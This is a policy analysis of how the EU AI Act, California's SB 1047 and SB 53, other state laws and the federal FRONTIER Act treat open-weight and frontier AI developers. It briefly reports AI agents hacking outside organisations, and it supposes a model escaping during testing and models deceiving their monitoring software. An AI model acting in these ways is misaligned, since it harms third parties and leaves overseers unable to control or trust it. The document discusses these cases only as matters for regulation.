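Transparency also explains much of why the exemption ends at the top tier. Publishing a model can replace some of its documentation, but not a test of whether the model helps people build weapons. Transparency alone does not explain why the documentation duties also return, since a model is just as transparent after its training passes 10^25 operations. The most likely reason is that the AI Office needs to know how a developer built a model before it can judge the developer's risk assessment.

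The same duties apply to both versions of the larger model. But the Commission expects developers to assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life, including while people use it, which is much harder once the weights are public. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, acknowledges this difficulty. It steers open developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models. This is close to the approach that the gpt-oss tests supported.

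### What counts as an open licence

The exemption depends on the licence and on payment as well as on downloadable weights. According to the European Commission, anyone must be free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence fails if it

- allows only research or non-commercial use,
- forbids redistribution,
- requires a further licence once a product has more than a certain number of users, or
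- requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

The developer may require people to credit it or to pass the model on under the same terms. It may also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups. It may verify who downloads the model, but it may not refuse them access because of their country.

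A developer loses the exemption if it charges for the model, makes users buy support before they can use it, or offers it only on its own website with advertisements. Collecting users' personal data also counts as payment, unless the developer needs the data strictly for security. Developers may still sell optional extras, so Alibaba can give away Qwen's weights and charge for running the model on its cloud.

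Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open almost certainly fails these conditions, because it requires larger hosting companies to make a separate agreement with Meta. The required label would pass as a form of credit, and the ban on military uses might pass as a safety measure. Failing may not matter, because the model is so large that it could easily be in the top tier, where the exemption does not apply.

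The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, including its capabilities, its limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a product. The developer does not have to publish the training code or data.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

The Act places these duties on a model's "provider", normally the organisation that develops it and offers it under its own name. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The Commission treats a change as significant if it took more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

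If a hospital-software company adapted the Seoul start-up's smaller model, it would become a provider only if the adaptation used more than 2 × 10^24 operations. Its duties would then cover only the changes and the new data. For the larger model, the threshold would be about 6.7 × 10^24 operations, and above it the software company would have to notify the Commission and take on the safety duties itself. The Commission says few modifications are this large now.

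If the modifier does not know how much computing the original model took and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model below the top tier is instead a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22. In the example, the software company's limit would fall from 2 × 10^24 operations to this figure, sixty times lower. Open developers below the top tier are exempt from documenting their training computing, so a small company that modifies one of their models could face paperwork it would have avoided if the developer had published that number.

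The compute test also misses the removal of a model's refusals, the modification that most worries critics of open weights. It takes very little computing, so someone who does it and republishes the result would not normally become a provider. The Commission could argue that such a person is a provider, because its underlying standard is a significant change in capability, generality or systemic risk, but its own rule of thumb on compute would weaken that argument.

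A company can become the provider of a model without modifying it. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from its model's market and a European company builds a product on the model anyway, the European company takes on the developer's duties. A small firm that doesn't read a model's terms could take on these duties without realizing it.

### Whether to exempt open non-frontier developers

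Many university models fall outside these rules. When the Commission proposed a different threshold for general-purpose models, its examples included several trained with less than 10^23 operations. It later dropped those examples because academic groups and research non-profits had built the models purely for research, so they did not represent what the Act should cover. The Act also covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if free of charge. A university that publishes a model only for other researchers may therefore have no duties under the Act, though a court could disagree if companies use the model.

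Larger non-profit projects probably exceed the threshold of 10^23 training operations. Training compute grows roughly with a model's size multiplied by the amount of training data. A model with one billion parameters typically takes 10^23 operations to train, and the larger of Ai2's Olmo 3 models has 32 billion parameters.

The main argument for exempting developers like Ai2 is that the burden of the lifted duties is out of proportion to their benefit. A laboratory whose model anyone can download can't send documentation to everyone building on it, as a closed developer can with its customers, because it doesn't know who they are. A description published next to the weights gives them the same information. Paying for a European representative is also a far greater burden for a laboratory with five staff than for OpenAI. The exemption reduces safety only slightly, because none of the lifted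 duties involves testing a model for dangerous abilities.

The economic argument is harder to assess. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open models contribute, so they infer a benefit from broader research. By one estimate, open science is worth €65–95 billion a year to the EU, and by another, open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. Those figures cover far more than AI models, and they don't measure how many open models would disappear if developers had to write more documentation.

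On the other side, weights cannot replace documentation, because the AI Office cannot work out from them how a developer tested a model or how much energy the training used. Companies that build on a model have their own duties under the Act, and if the developer documents little, each has to investigate the model separately. The required information on use and limitations covers only part of what these companies need.

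Lifting the duty to appoint a representative is the most questionable part of the exemption. If a developer outside the EU has no representative, the AI Office has nobody in its jurisdiction to answer its letters. Requiring developers to name a contact person would cost a small laboratory almost nothing and solve most of this problem.

Openness is also a poor indicator of risk. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others, and they argue against treating such models as one group. The Act separates them with its top tier, but this works only to the extent that training compute tracks capability. The exemption seems reasonable for Ai2, but for a developer like Moonshot, that depends on whether the Commission uses its power to designate models for the top tier.

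Qiu and colleagues describe criticism of developers that call their models open-source while concealing important design decisions. The EU's licence conditions exclude some of these developers from the exemption, but not those that publish weights under a permissive licence and keep their data and code private. Whether the exemption rewards these developers for openness or only for the label depends on what "open" should mean. Singapore's framework sets a stricter standard, under which an open-source developer should provide everything needed to retrain the model from scratch.

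The exemption rewards a permissive licence more than transparency, although transparency is half of its justification. A university that publishes its weights, code and data under a research-only licence does not qualify, while a company that publishes little beyond its weights does if anyone may use them commercially. Judging by the formal model of openness rules described earlier, the exemption will probably attract mainly weaker developers.

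### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers in the top tier. Developers that sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign have to explain their own methods of complying to the AI Office and can expect more requests for information.

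Euronews (2025) reported 26 initial signatories to the code. By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories, plus xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, which signed only the safety chapter. The table compares the list with the developers' types in late 2026.

| Type | Signed in full | Signed in part | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
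| Closed frontier | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | xAI | None |
| Open frontier | Amazon, Mistral (borderline) | None | Meta, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba |
| Closed non-frontier | Cohere | None | None |
| Open non-frontier | None | None | Nvidia, Ai2 |

The other full signatories include Microsoft, IBM and a number of smaller firms, such as Germany's Aleph Alpha.

Closed developers signed the Code much more readily than open ones, as their interests would suggest. Signing commits closed frontier developers to tests and policies that they mostly had already. An exempt open developer gains less from signing, because the transparency chapter helps developers show that they have met duties from which it is exempt.

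Nationality explains the pattern about as well. Three of the four open frontier developers that did not sign are Chinese, and TechInformed noted that the original list of signatories had no Chinese companies. Amazon signed before it released Ergo, its strongest open model, so its signature is weak evidence about open frontier developers.

Meta is a better test because it switched from open to closed. When it refused to sign the Code in 2025, it was publishing Llama's weights and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". It was still missing from the list of signatories in September 2026, five months after it became a closed developer with Muse Spark. Its public arguments for openness changed with its release plans, but its attitude to the Code apparently stayed the same.

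xAI accepted the chapter with the heaviest safety duties and rejected the two that every general-purpose developer can use, accusing the Code of "overreach". That suggests it objected more to disclosure and copyright rules than to safety testing. It must still meet those duties by other means, as must every developer that did not sign.

### The Omnibus and the first months of enforcement

The EU amended the Act shortly before enforcement began. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July and was published on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Omnibus appears not to have changed the thresholds or the open-source exemption. Your AI Reference, an anonymous website, said the political agreement in May left the core duties for general-purpose models unchanged.

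The Digital Omnibus did widen the AI Office's role. The Office now has exclusive responsibility for products built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. This mostly affects large developers with their own chatbots. The rule does not cover a start-up that builds a product on another company's open weights.

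The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is proportionally much higher for small developers. A company with a turnover of €20 million could be fined €15 million, or three quarters of a year's revenue, while the maximum for a company with a turnover of €50 billion is €1.5 billion, or 3%.

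The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers in the top tier got additional questions about their safety duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish blog post by TIC's en la Web, reports that there were more than thirty recipients and that a separate set of copyright questions was aimed especially at developers that had published no summary of their training data. Open developers must also publish such a summary, so some may have received requests, but the Commission has not named the recipients.

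The publicly known safety inquiries concern two closed frontier developers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. In November the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined any developer.

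It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. But the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its main training run, and it treats some internal uses as equivalent to a release. A court may have to decide whether the exclusion applies to an agent that its developer was still testing.

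The top tier also relies heavily on what developers report about themselves. Uuk describes an open letter from three civil-society groups asking the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, including those about computing use. Without that capacity, the Commission may find it hard to tell whether a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations used 2 × 10^25.

The Commission's strongest power is also much weaker against open models. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI could comply by switching off a hosted model for European customers, but Moonshot could take down only its own copy of Kimi's weights, not the copies others have downloaded.

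## California's SB 1047 and SB 53: thresholds by compute and revenue

California's legislators faced the problem of recalling open models two years before the European Commission did. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to switch them off, which nobody can do to copies on other people's computers. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, limited the duty to models that a developer controls, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025. It sorts developers by training compute and revenue, and their duties are the same whether or not they publish their weights.

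### What SB 1047 would have required

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws, would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The developer would have estimated the cost itself. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation.

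SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training a covered model, developers would have had to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down and write a safety protocol. Before release, the bill would have required them to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, they could not have released the model. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

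The shutdown duty alarmed people who use open models. In June 2024 the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a model, the model itself, and all modified copies "controlled by a developer". Read literally, the condition about control did not cover the model itself, so Meta might have needed a way to stop every downloaded copy of a future Llama. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) called this a misconception and said downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch". The later text applied the condition to the original model too.

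With that change, a closed developer would have needed the ability to shut down its whole service, while an open developer would have needed to be able to shut down only its own training runs and copies of the model. The duty was therefore much lighter for open developers, although the bill never mentioned openness as a reason.

### Who answers for a modified open model

Open developers also feared liability for what other people did with their weights. SB 1047 required a developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the model's "derivatives" caused a critical harm. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The safety protocol had to explain how the developer tested for later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. According to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of the bill already counted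 dangerous abilities that would appear only after fine-tuning.

Under SB 1047, anyone who retrained a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become its new developer. Below that threshold, the original developer would have stayed responsible, according to the blogger thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*.

Suppose Meta had published a covered model, and a criminal had spent $20,000 removing its refusals and then used it to shut down a power grid, causing $600 million of damage. The criminal would have broken other laws but had no duties under SB 1047. The state could have fined Meta if Meta's failure to take reasonable care had caused or materially enabled the attack. If a software company had instead spent $15 million and 4 × 10^25 operations retraining the model, that company would have been the developer of the new version.

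SB 1047 was untidily drafted on this point. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used less than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, which would have excluded the $20,000 modification under debate. thezvi's reading is almost certainly what Wiener intended, but a court might have had to confirm it.

The objection to this rule is that an open developer cannot foresee every modification or watch for misuse, so its safest course would be to publish nothing. In the bill's defence, reasonable care is a much weaker standard than liability for all harm. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's own actions had not caused or materially enabled. Only the original developer can test a model before the weights are public. A year later, OpenAI tested a version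 of gpt-oss that it had deliberately made more dangerous, which is a fair example of what reasonable care might have meant.

In 2024, though, there was no such example, and a developer would have learned only in court whether its tests were good enough. The penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million. The open developers' complaint about uncertainty was a good one, but it was a stronger argument for defining the required steps more clearly than for having no duty at all.

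### Newsom's reasons for the veto

On 29 September 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which Silicon Valley opposed (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill set strict standards for even basic functions if a large system performed them, and took no account of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting. Finally, he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

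His message doesn't mention open models or liability for modified copies, the subjects of much of the public argument.

The first two reasons conflict. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the bill covered too few developers, and correcting that would have burdened the start-ups whose innovation Newsom wanted to protect. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserved most of its duties for companies with high revenue, so his worry about small models is unlikely to have decided the veto. The more important change was that SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose how they manage risk, whereas SB 1047 would have made them liable for harm.

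### SB 53's two tiers

Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The computing must be the developer's own, so a start-up that lightly retrains someone else's open model does not qualify. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

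| Provision | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its languages and intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovery | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes |
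| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it yearly | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Run an anonymous channel for employees' warnings | No | Yes |
| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

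SB 53 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. A large frontier developer chooses its own thresholds, publishes them and must then keep to them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called this a "very light-touch approach". A developer with a lax framework could still comply with the law, although journalists and competitors could read the framework and point out that it is lax.

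SB 53 covers open developers without giving them special treatment. It defines releasing a model as making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes both downloads and hosted services. A developer's framework must describe how it secures unreleased weights, so publishing the weights breaks no rule. SB 53 also drops the shutdown duty in SB 1047. A July 2025 draft would have required developers only to disclose whether they could shut a model down, with an exemption for models they no longer controlled, but the final law omits that requirement too.

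Open and closed developers both have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but an open developer may never discover what someone did with a downloaded copy. California will therefore probably receive fewer reports about open models, even if people misuse them just as often.

The compute threshold also excludes some developers whose models score near the top. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of the computing set by California's threshold. Based on that model alone, Moonshot is not a frontier developer under SB 53 and has none of the duties in the table, whatever its revenue.

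### The yearly review of definitions

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of both kinds of developer. It must consult academics, companies and the open-source community, and consider federal and international thresholds. It should prefer simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can check.

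No single measure does well on all of these. A developer cannot know a model's test scores before training it, and outsiders often cannot check a developer's compute or a private start-up's revenue.

The department can only advise the legislature. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute threshold, and an earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine the covered developers by regulation. Wiener dropped that provision in the final round of amendments. If training becomes much cheaper, the law will miss capable models until legislators amend it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) still lists which companies to cover as one of the choices California faces in carrying out the law.

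### The same model from two companies

Suppose two Californian companies, Harrow and Pell, each train a model in the same way, using 2 × 10^26 operations, and the models have identical abilities. Harrow's revenue last year was $600 million and Pell's was $40 million. Both companies release their models in March, after internal tests show that the models give novices considerable help in making a dangerous pathogen.

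Harrow must publish a summary of that result, state how far outsiders took part in the assessment, and describe what else it did to follow its framework. If the framework rules out releasing such a model and Harrow releases it anyway, the attorney general can sue. Pell must publish its web address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Pell may not lie about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to run a pathogen test or mention one it has run.

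In June, both companies discover that their models have been deceiving the monitoring software in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Both miss the 15-day deadline for telling the state. Harrow faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or about 0.17% of its revenue. Pell has broken the same rule, but the law's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. An employee Pell had punished for raising the alarm could still sue the company.

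Pell would move into the upper tier in the year after its revenue passed $500 million. It would move sooner if Harrow bought it, because the law adds up the revenue of affiliated companies. Publishing the weights would not change how the law treats either company. In the EU, both would have the full set of duties from the start, since their models were trained with more than 10^25 operations and the classification doesn't depend on revenue.

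### From $100 million to $500 million

SB 1047's $100 million threshold was based on the cost of training a model. According to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024), Wiener defended this threshold and the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning as a way to exempt most smaller start-ups.

SB 53 had only a compute threshold in early July 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) then added a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million, to avoid burdening smaller start-ups. It took the figure from Anthropic, which had used it that month in a proposal for transparency rules.

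Amendments in early September raised the figure to $500 million. The Assembly committee lists the increase among several changes meant to answer the bill's opponents. Other changes on the list cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

The same amendments created the lower tier, which added duties for some small companies. Under the July plan, a developer with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue of $300 million would have had the full duties, and it now has only the basic ones. A developer with the same kind of model and revenue of $50 million would have had no duties and now has the basic ones too.

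### Whether to spare small developers

The legislature spared small developers in order to get warnings about "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on those companies. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic added that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models.

These are good reasons for the compute threshold, which already excludes nearly all start-ups and universities, but weaker reasons for the revenue threshold, which matters only to a company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations. SB 1047 paired that number with a training cost of $100 million. A company that can spend close to that on one model can probably afford to summarise its risk assessment. If the summary and the tests behind it cost $2 million, that is 2% of a $100 million training budget. Revenue is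 also a poor measure of what a laboratory funded mainly by investors can afford.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the exemption and wanted SB 53 to "focus on model risk, not developer size". They quoted the expert group Newsom convened after the veto, which found that thresholds based on a developer's general properties "seem to be generally undesirable". The group wrote that small organisations can build influential and risky models, and gave DeepSeek as an example. Such thresholds can also catch huge companies in other industries that are only trying out AI.

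SB 53 avoids the second problem, because a bank with $50 billion in revenue has no duties unless it trains a model above 10^26 operations. DeepSeek is also a weak example to use against the revenue threshold. It became famous for training good models cheaply, so the compute threshold would probably exclude it whatever its revenue. DeepSeek is a better example of why a compute threshold needs regular updating.

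Still, a pathogen made with Pell's model would kill as many people as one made with Harrow's, and a small company may well have weaker security and fewer people checking its work. The legislature partly concedes this in its findings, where it says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation.

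The federal FRONTIER Act relies on other arguments for entity-based triggers. SB 53 would probably have been better if it had required a short risk summary from everyone above the compute threshold and reserved more demanding duties, such as quarterly reports, for large companies. Its lower tier already has a suitable structure for this, but it doesn't require the most important information or penalise developers for withholding it.

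### New York, Illinois and Massachusetts

New York and Illinois have since followed California, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeated ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to SB 53, with the same $500 million revenue threshold and penalties reduced to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois's SB 315 differs from California's law by requiring a yearly outside audit, which mainly checks whether a developer follows its own safety rules and makes the required disclosures (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion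 as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*).

Massachusetts may go further. In July 2026 its Senate passed a provision requiring independent reviews of leading developers' frontier models at least once every 120 days. Reviewers would judge how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe, without relying on the developer's own guidelines. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development. The provision would apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million and carry fines of up to $3 million, according to *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), a Chinese financial news digest from CFi.CN.

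Repeated reviews suit closed models better than open ones, because a developer who learns something new about an open model can warn defenders and adjust the next release but cannot change the copies people already have.

The provision may never become law. It is part of an economic development bill, and the version the state's House passed has no AI provisions. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that negotiators from the two chambers had still not agreed in early December. The bill fails if they don't finish by 5 January 2027.

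### What the leading companies said

OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote letters opposing SB 1047 in the summer of 2024. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, posted that August that California should probably pass it. After amendments, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it still found parts of the bill "concerning or ambiguous".

Positions on SB 53 were less public. Anthropic was the only one of the five on the Assembly committee's September 2025 list of supporters and opponents. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025, asking California to accept compliance with federal or European rules in place of state rules.

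| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Massachusetts bill (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for federal or EU compliance to count | Opposes the 120-day reviews; prefers Illinois's law |
| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Supported | Supports |
| Google | Opposed | Not on the committee's list | At odds with Anthropic |
| Meta | Opposed | Not on the committee's list; later called the law a positive step | No position found |
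| xAI | Musk in favour | Not on the committee's list | No position found |

There is little evidence of Google's position on the Massachusetts bill, though The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* places it on the opposite side from Anthropic. OpenAI has explained its position in more detail. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, told Ryan that frequent reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. He compared Illinois's audit to a yearly car inspection, and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

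OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, although it would have covered their open competitors and exempted small ones. Their opposition contradicts the common expectation that leading closed developers welcome regulation. Meta's opposition was easier to predict, because in 2024 it was publishing Llama's weights and could have been held responsible for other people's modifications. Musk's support is harder to explain by self-interest, because the bill would also have covered xAI.

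The evidence better fits a narrower prediction, that closed frontier developers prefer duties they already fulfil. OpenAI accepts Illinois's audits of the company's own safety rules but resists letting outsiders apply rules of their own. Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and other leading developers already followed. It also argued that without a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. A company that already spends money on such work benefits if its rivals must do the same.

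That explanation is hard to apply to the Massachusetts bill. Outside reviews every 120 days would be a new burden for Anthropic, and its small rivals would be exempt. Anthropic also supplied the original revenue threshold for SB 53, which exempted small competitors. A company trying to crush start-ups would have asked for rules that covered them. The rule would still bind Meta, which publishes its model weights and earns far more than $500 million, so Anthropic might gain some advantage over Meta.

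The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a critic of SB 53 whose members include Google and Meta, made the request that most resembles regulatory capture. It asked for models to be judged regardless of their developers' size, which would have extended the law's heavier duties to small companies. The association may have been sincere about the risk, or it may have hoped a broader bill would attract more opponents. In the same letter, it asked for smaller penalties and 60 days to correct violations, which would have made the duties lighter for its own members.

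## The FRONTIER Act and the case for regulating companies instead of models

In June 2025, the expert group that Governor Newsom had convened advised against thresholds based on a developer's general properties. Three weeks later, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued for that kind of threshold in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They think frontier rules should apply to a company based on its spending on AI, and much less on the properties of any one model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that six members of Congress introduced in July 2026, uses training compute to decide which developers it covers and money to decide how much each must do.

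### The case against regulating models or uses

Model-based triggers usually rely on training compute, as SB 1047 did with its threshold of 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this threshold was out of date almost at once. Around the time SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, which does better the longer it reasons. A count of training operations doesn't include the computing a model uses while it answers. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly used less training compute than the threshold.

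The count of training operations is also hard to define. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for its main training run, 2 × 10^25 for work repeated after a crash, and 3 × 10^25 to generate training data with another model. The total ranges from 7 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26, depending on what counts, so one state's law might cover the model while its neighbour's does not. The European Commission has since settled some of these questions for the EU, but training methods keep changing.

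A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous ability. But developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities, and the public still relies on developers for most of what it knows about the risks.

Some risks don't come from the properties of any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a skilled agent with no knowledge of pathogens and the other is a weak model with extensive knowledge of them.

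Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject use-based rules, which apply to what people do with AI. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect access to jobs, loans and other services. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. And a business using a model can do little about deceptive behaviour the model acquired in training.

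The first point is mainly an objection to one very broad bill, since a narrow rule, such as one against letting AI run a power station unsupervised, would not affect job advertisements. The second point applies to any use-based rule for frontier risks.

### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. A high threshold spares start-ups and lets a regulator with few experts focus on a handful of companies. A spending threshold should also need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

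An entity-based law also wouldn't have to define what counts as a new model, which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals, and whenever it made a major decision, on any dangerous abilities it had found in its systems.

Supporters of regulating companies instead of models compare AI developers with banks and drugmakers. A bank's failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so American law often regulates the whole bank. A drugmaker's actions rarely make a drug riskier after it has left the factory, so the law regulates each drug.

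Hosted models are like the bank's products in this respect, because their developers must keep defending them against new attacks. Open weights are more like the drug, because nothing Meta changes in its procedures now will make the downloaded copies of Muse Spark safer. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't discuss this difference, but their comparison seems to support checking each open model before release, which is closer to the model-based regulation they want to de-emphasise.

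One objection is that a company might split its research spending among several subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Advocates of regulating companies reply that courts already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that the split would be obvious.

The other objection, which they find more worrying, is that dangerous abilities might spread to models well behind the frontier. They argue that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. For everyone else, they admit they "do not have any very good answer". They favour spending heavily on society's defences, and fear that strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty.

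### Dangerous small companies and harmless large ones

Suppose a biotechnology start-up spends $30 million retraining a published model on data about viruses, and the retrained model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The start-up has no duties, because its spending is only 3% of the $1 billion threshold.

A compute threshold of 10^26 operations would probably miss the start-up too. Only a test of what the model can do, or a regulator that can designate individual models, as in the EU, would reliably cover it. The example therefore supports adding a power to designate models to an entity-based law more than it supports returning to a compute threshold.

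The sample law covers a retailer that spends $1.5 billion a year developing general-purpose shopping assistants, even if its models are no better than ones anyone can download, because the definition depends on what the research is for, not how well it goes. If compliance costs $5 million, that is about 0.3% of the retailer's AI budget. The larger problem may be that government experts would spend time on the retailer that they could have spent examining a more dangerous company.

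Missing the start-up could be far worse than burdening the retailer. Regulating only companies that meet both a compute test and a spending test would spare the retailer but make the start-up even easier to miss. Regulating companies that meet either test would make the start-up harder to miss but burden the retailer. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention both designs without choosing between them.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

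The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) imposes its heavier duties only on developers that meet both a compute test and a financial test. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. To fall into either of the upper two tiers, a developer must also meet thresholds for both revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, counting affiliated companies.

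| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | Any | Above $50 million | Above $5 billion |
| AI spending over 36 months | Any | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
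| Obey emergency orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pay for a yearly compliance audit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Register with the government and disclose major owners | No | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have a licensed outside body assess its safeguards at least every six months | No | No | Yes |

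Much of this resembles California's SB 53, but a new federal official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a developer could not satisfy the law by writing a lax one.

In the yearly audit, an auditor checks whether a developer has kept to its own framework. In the six-monthly assessment, a licensed body also judges whether the framework and the developer's other safeguards are good enough, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The bill doesn't prescribe a method for weighing, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death. Each licensed body would propose its own method, which the Under Secretary would have to approve.

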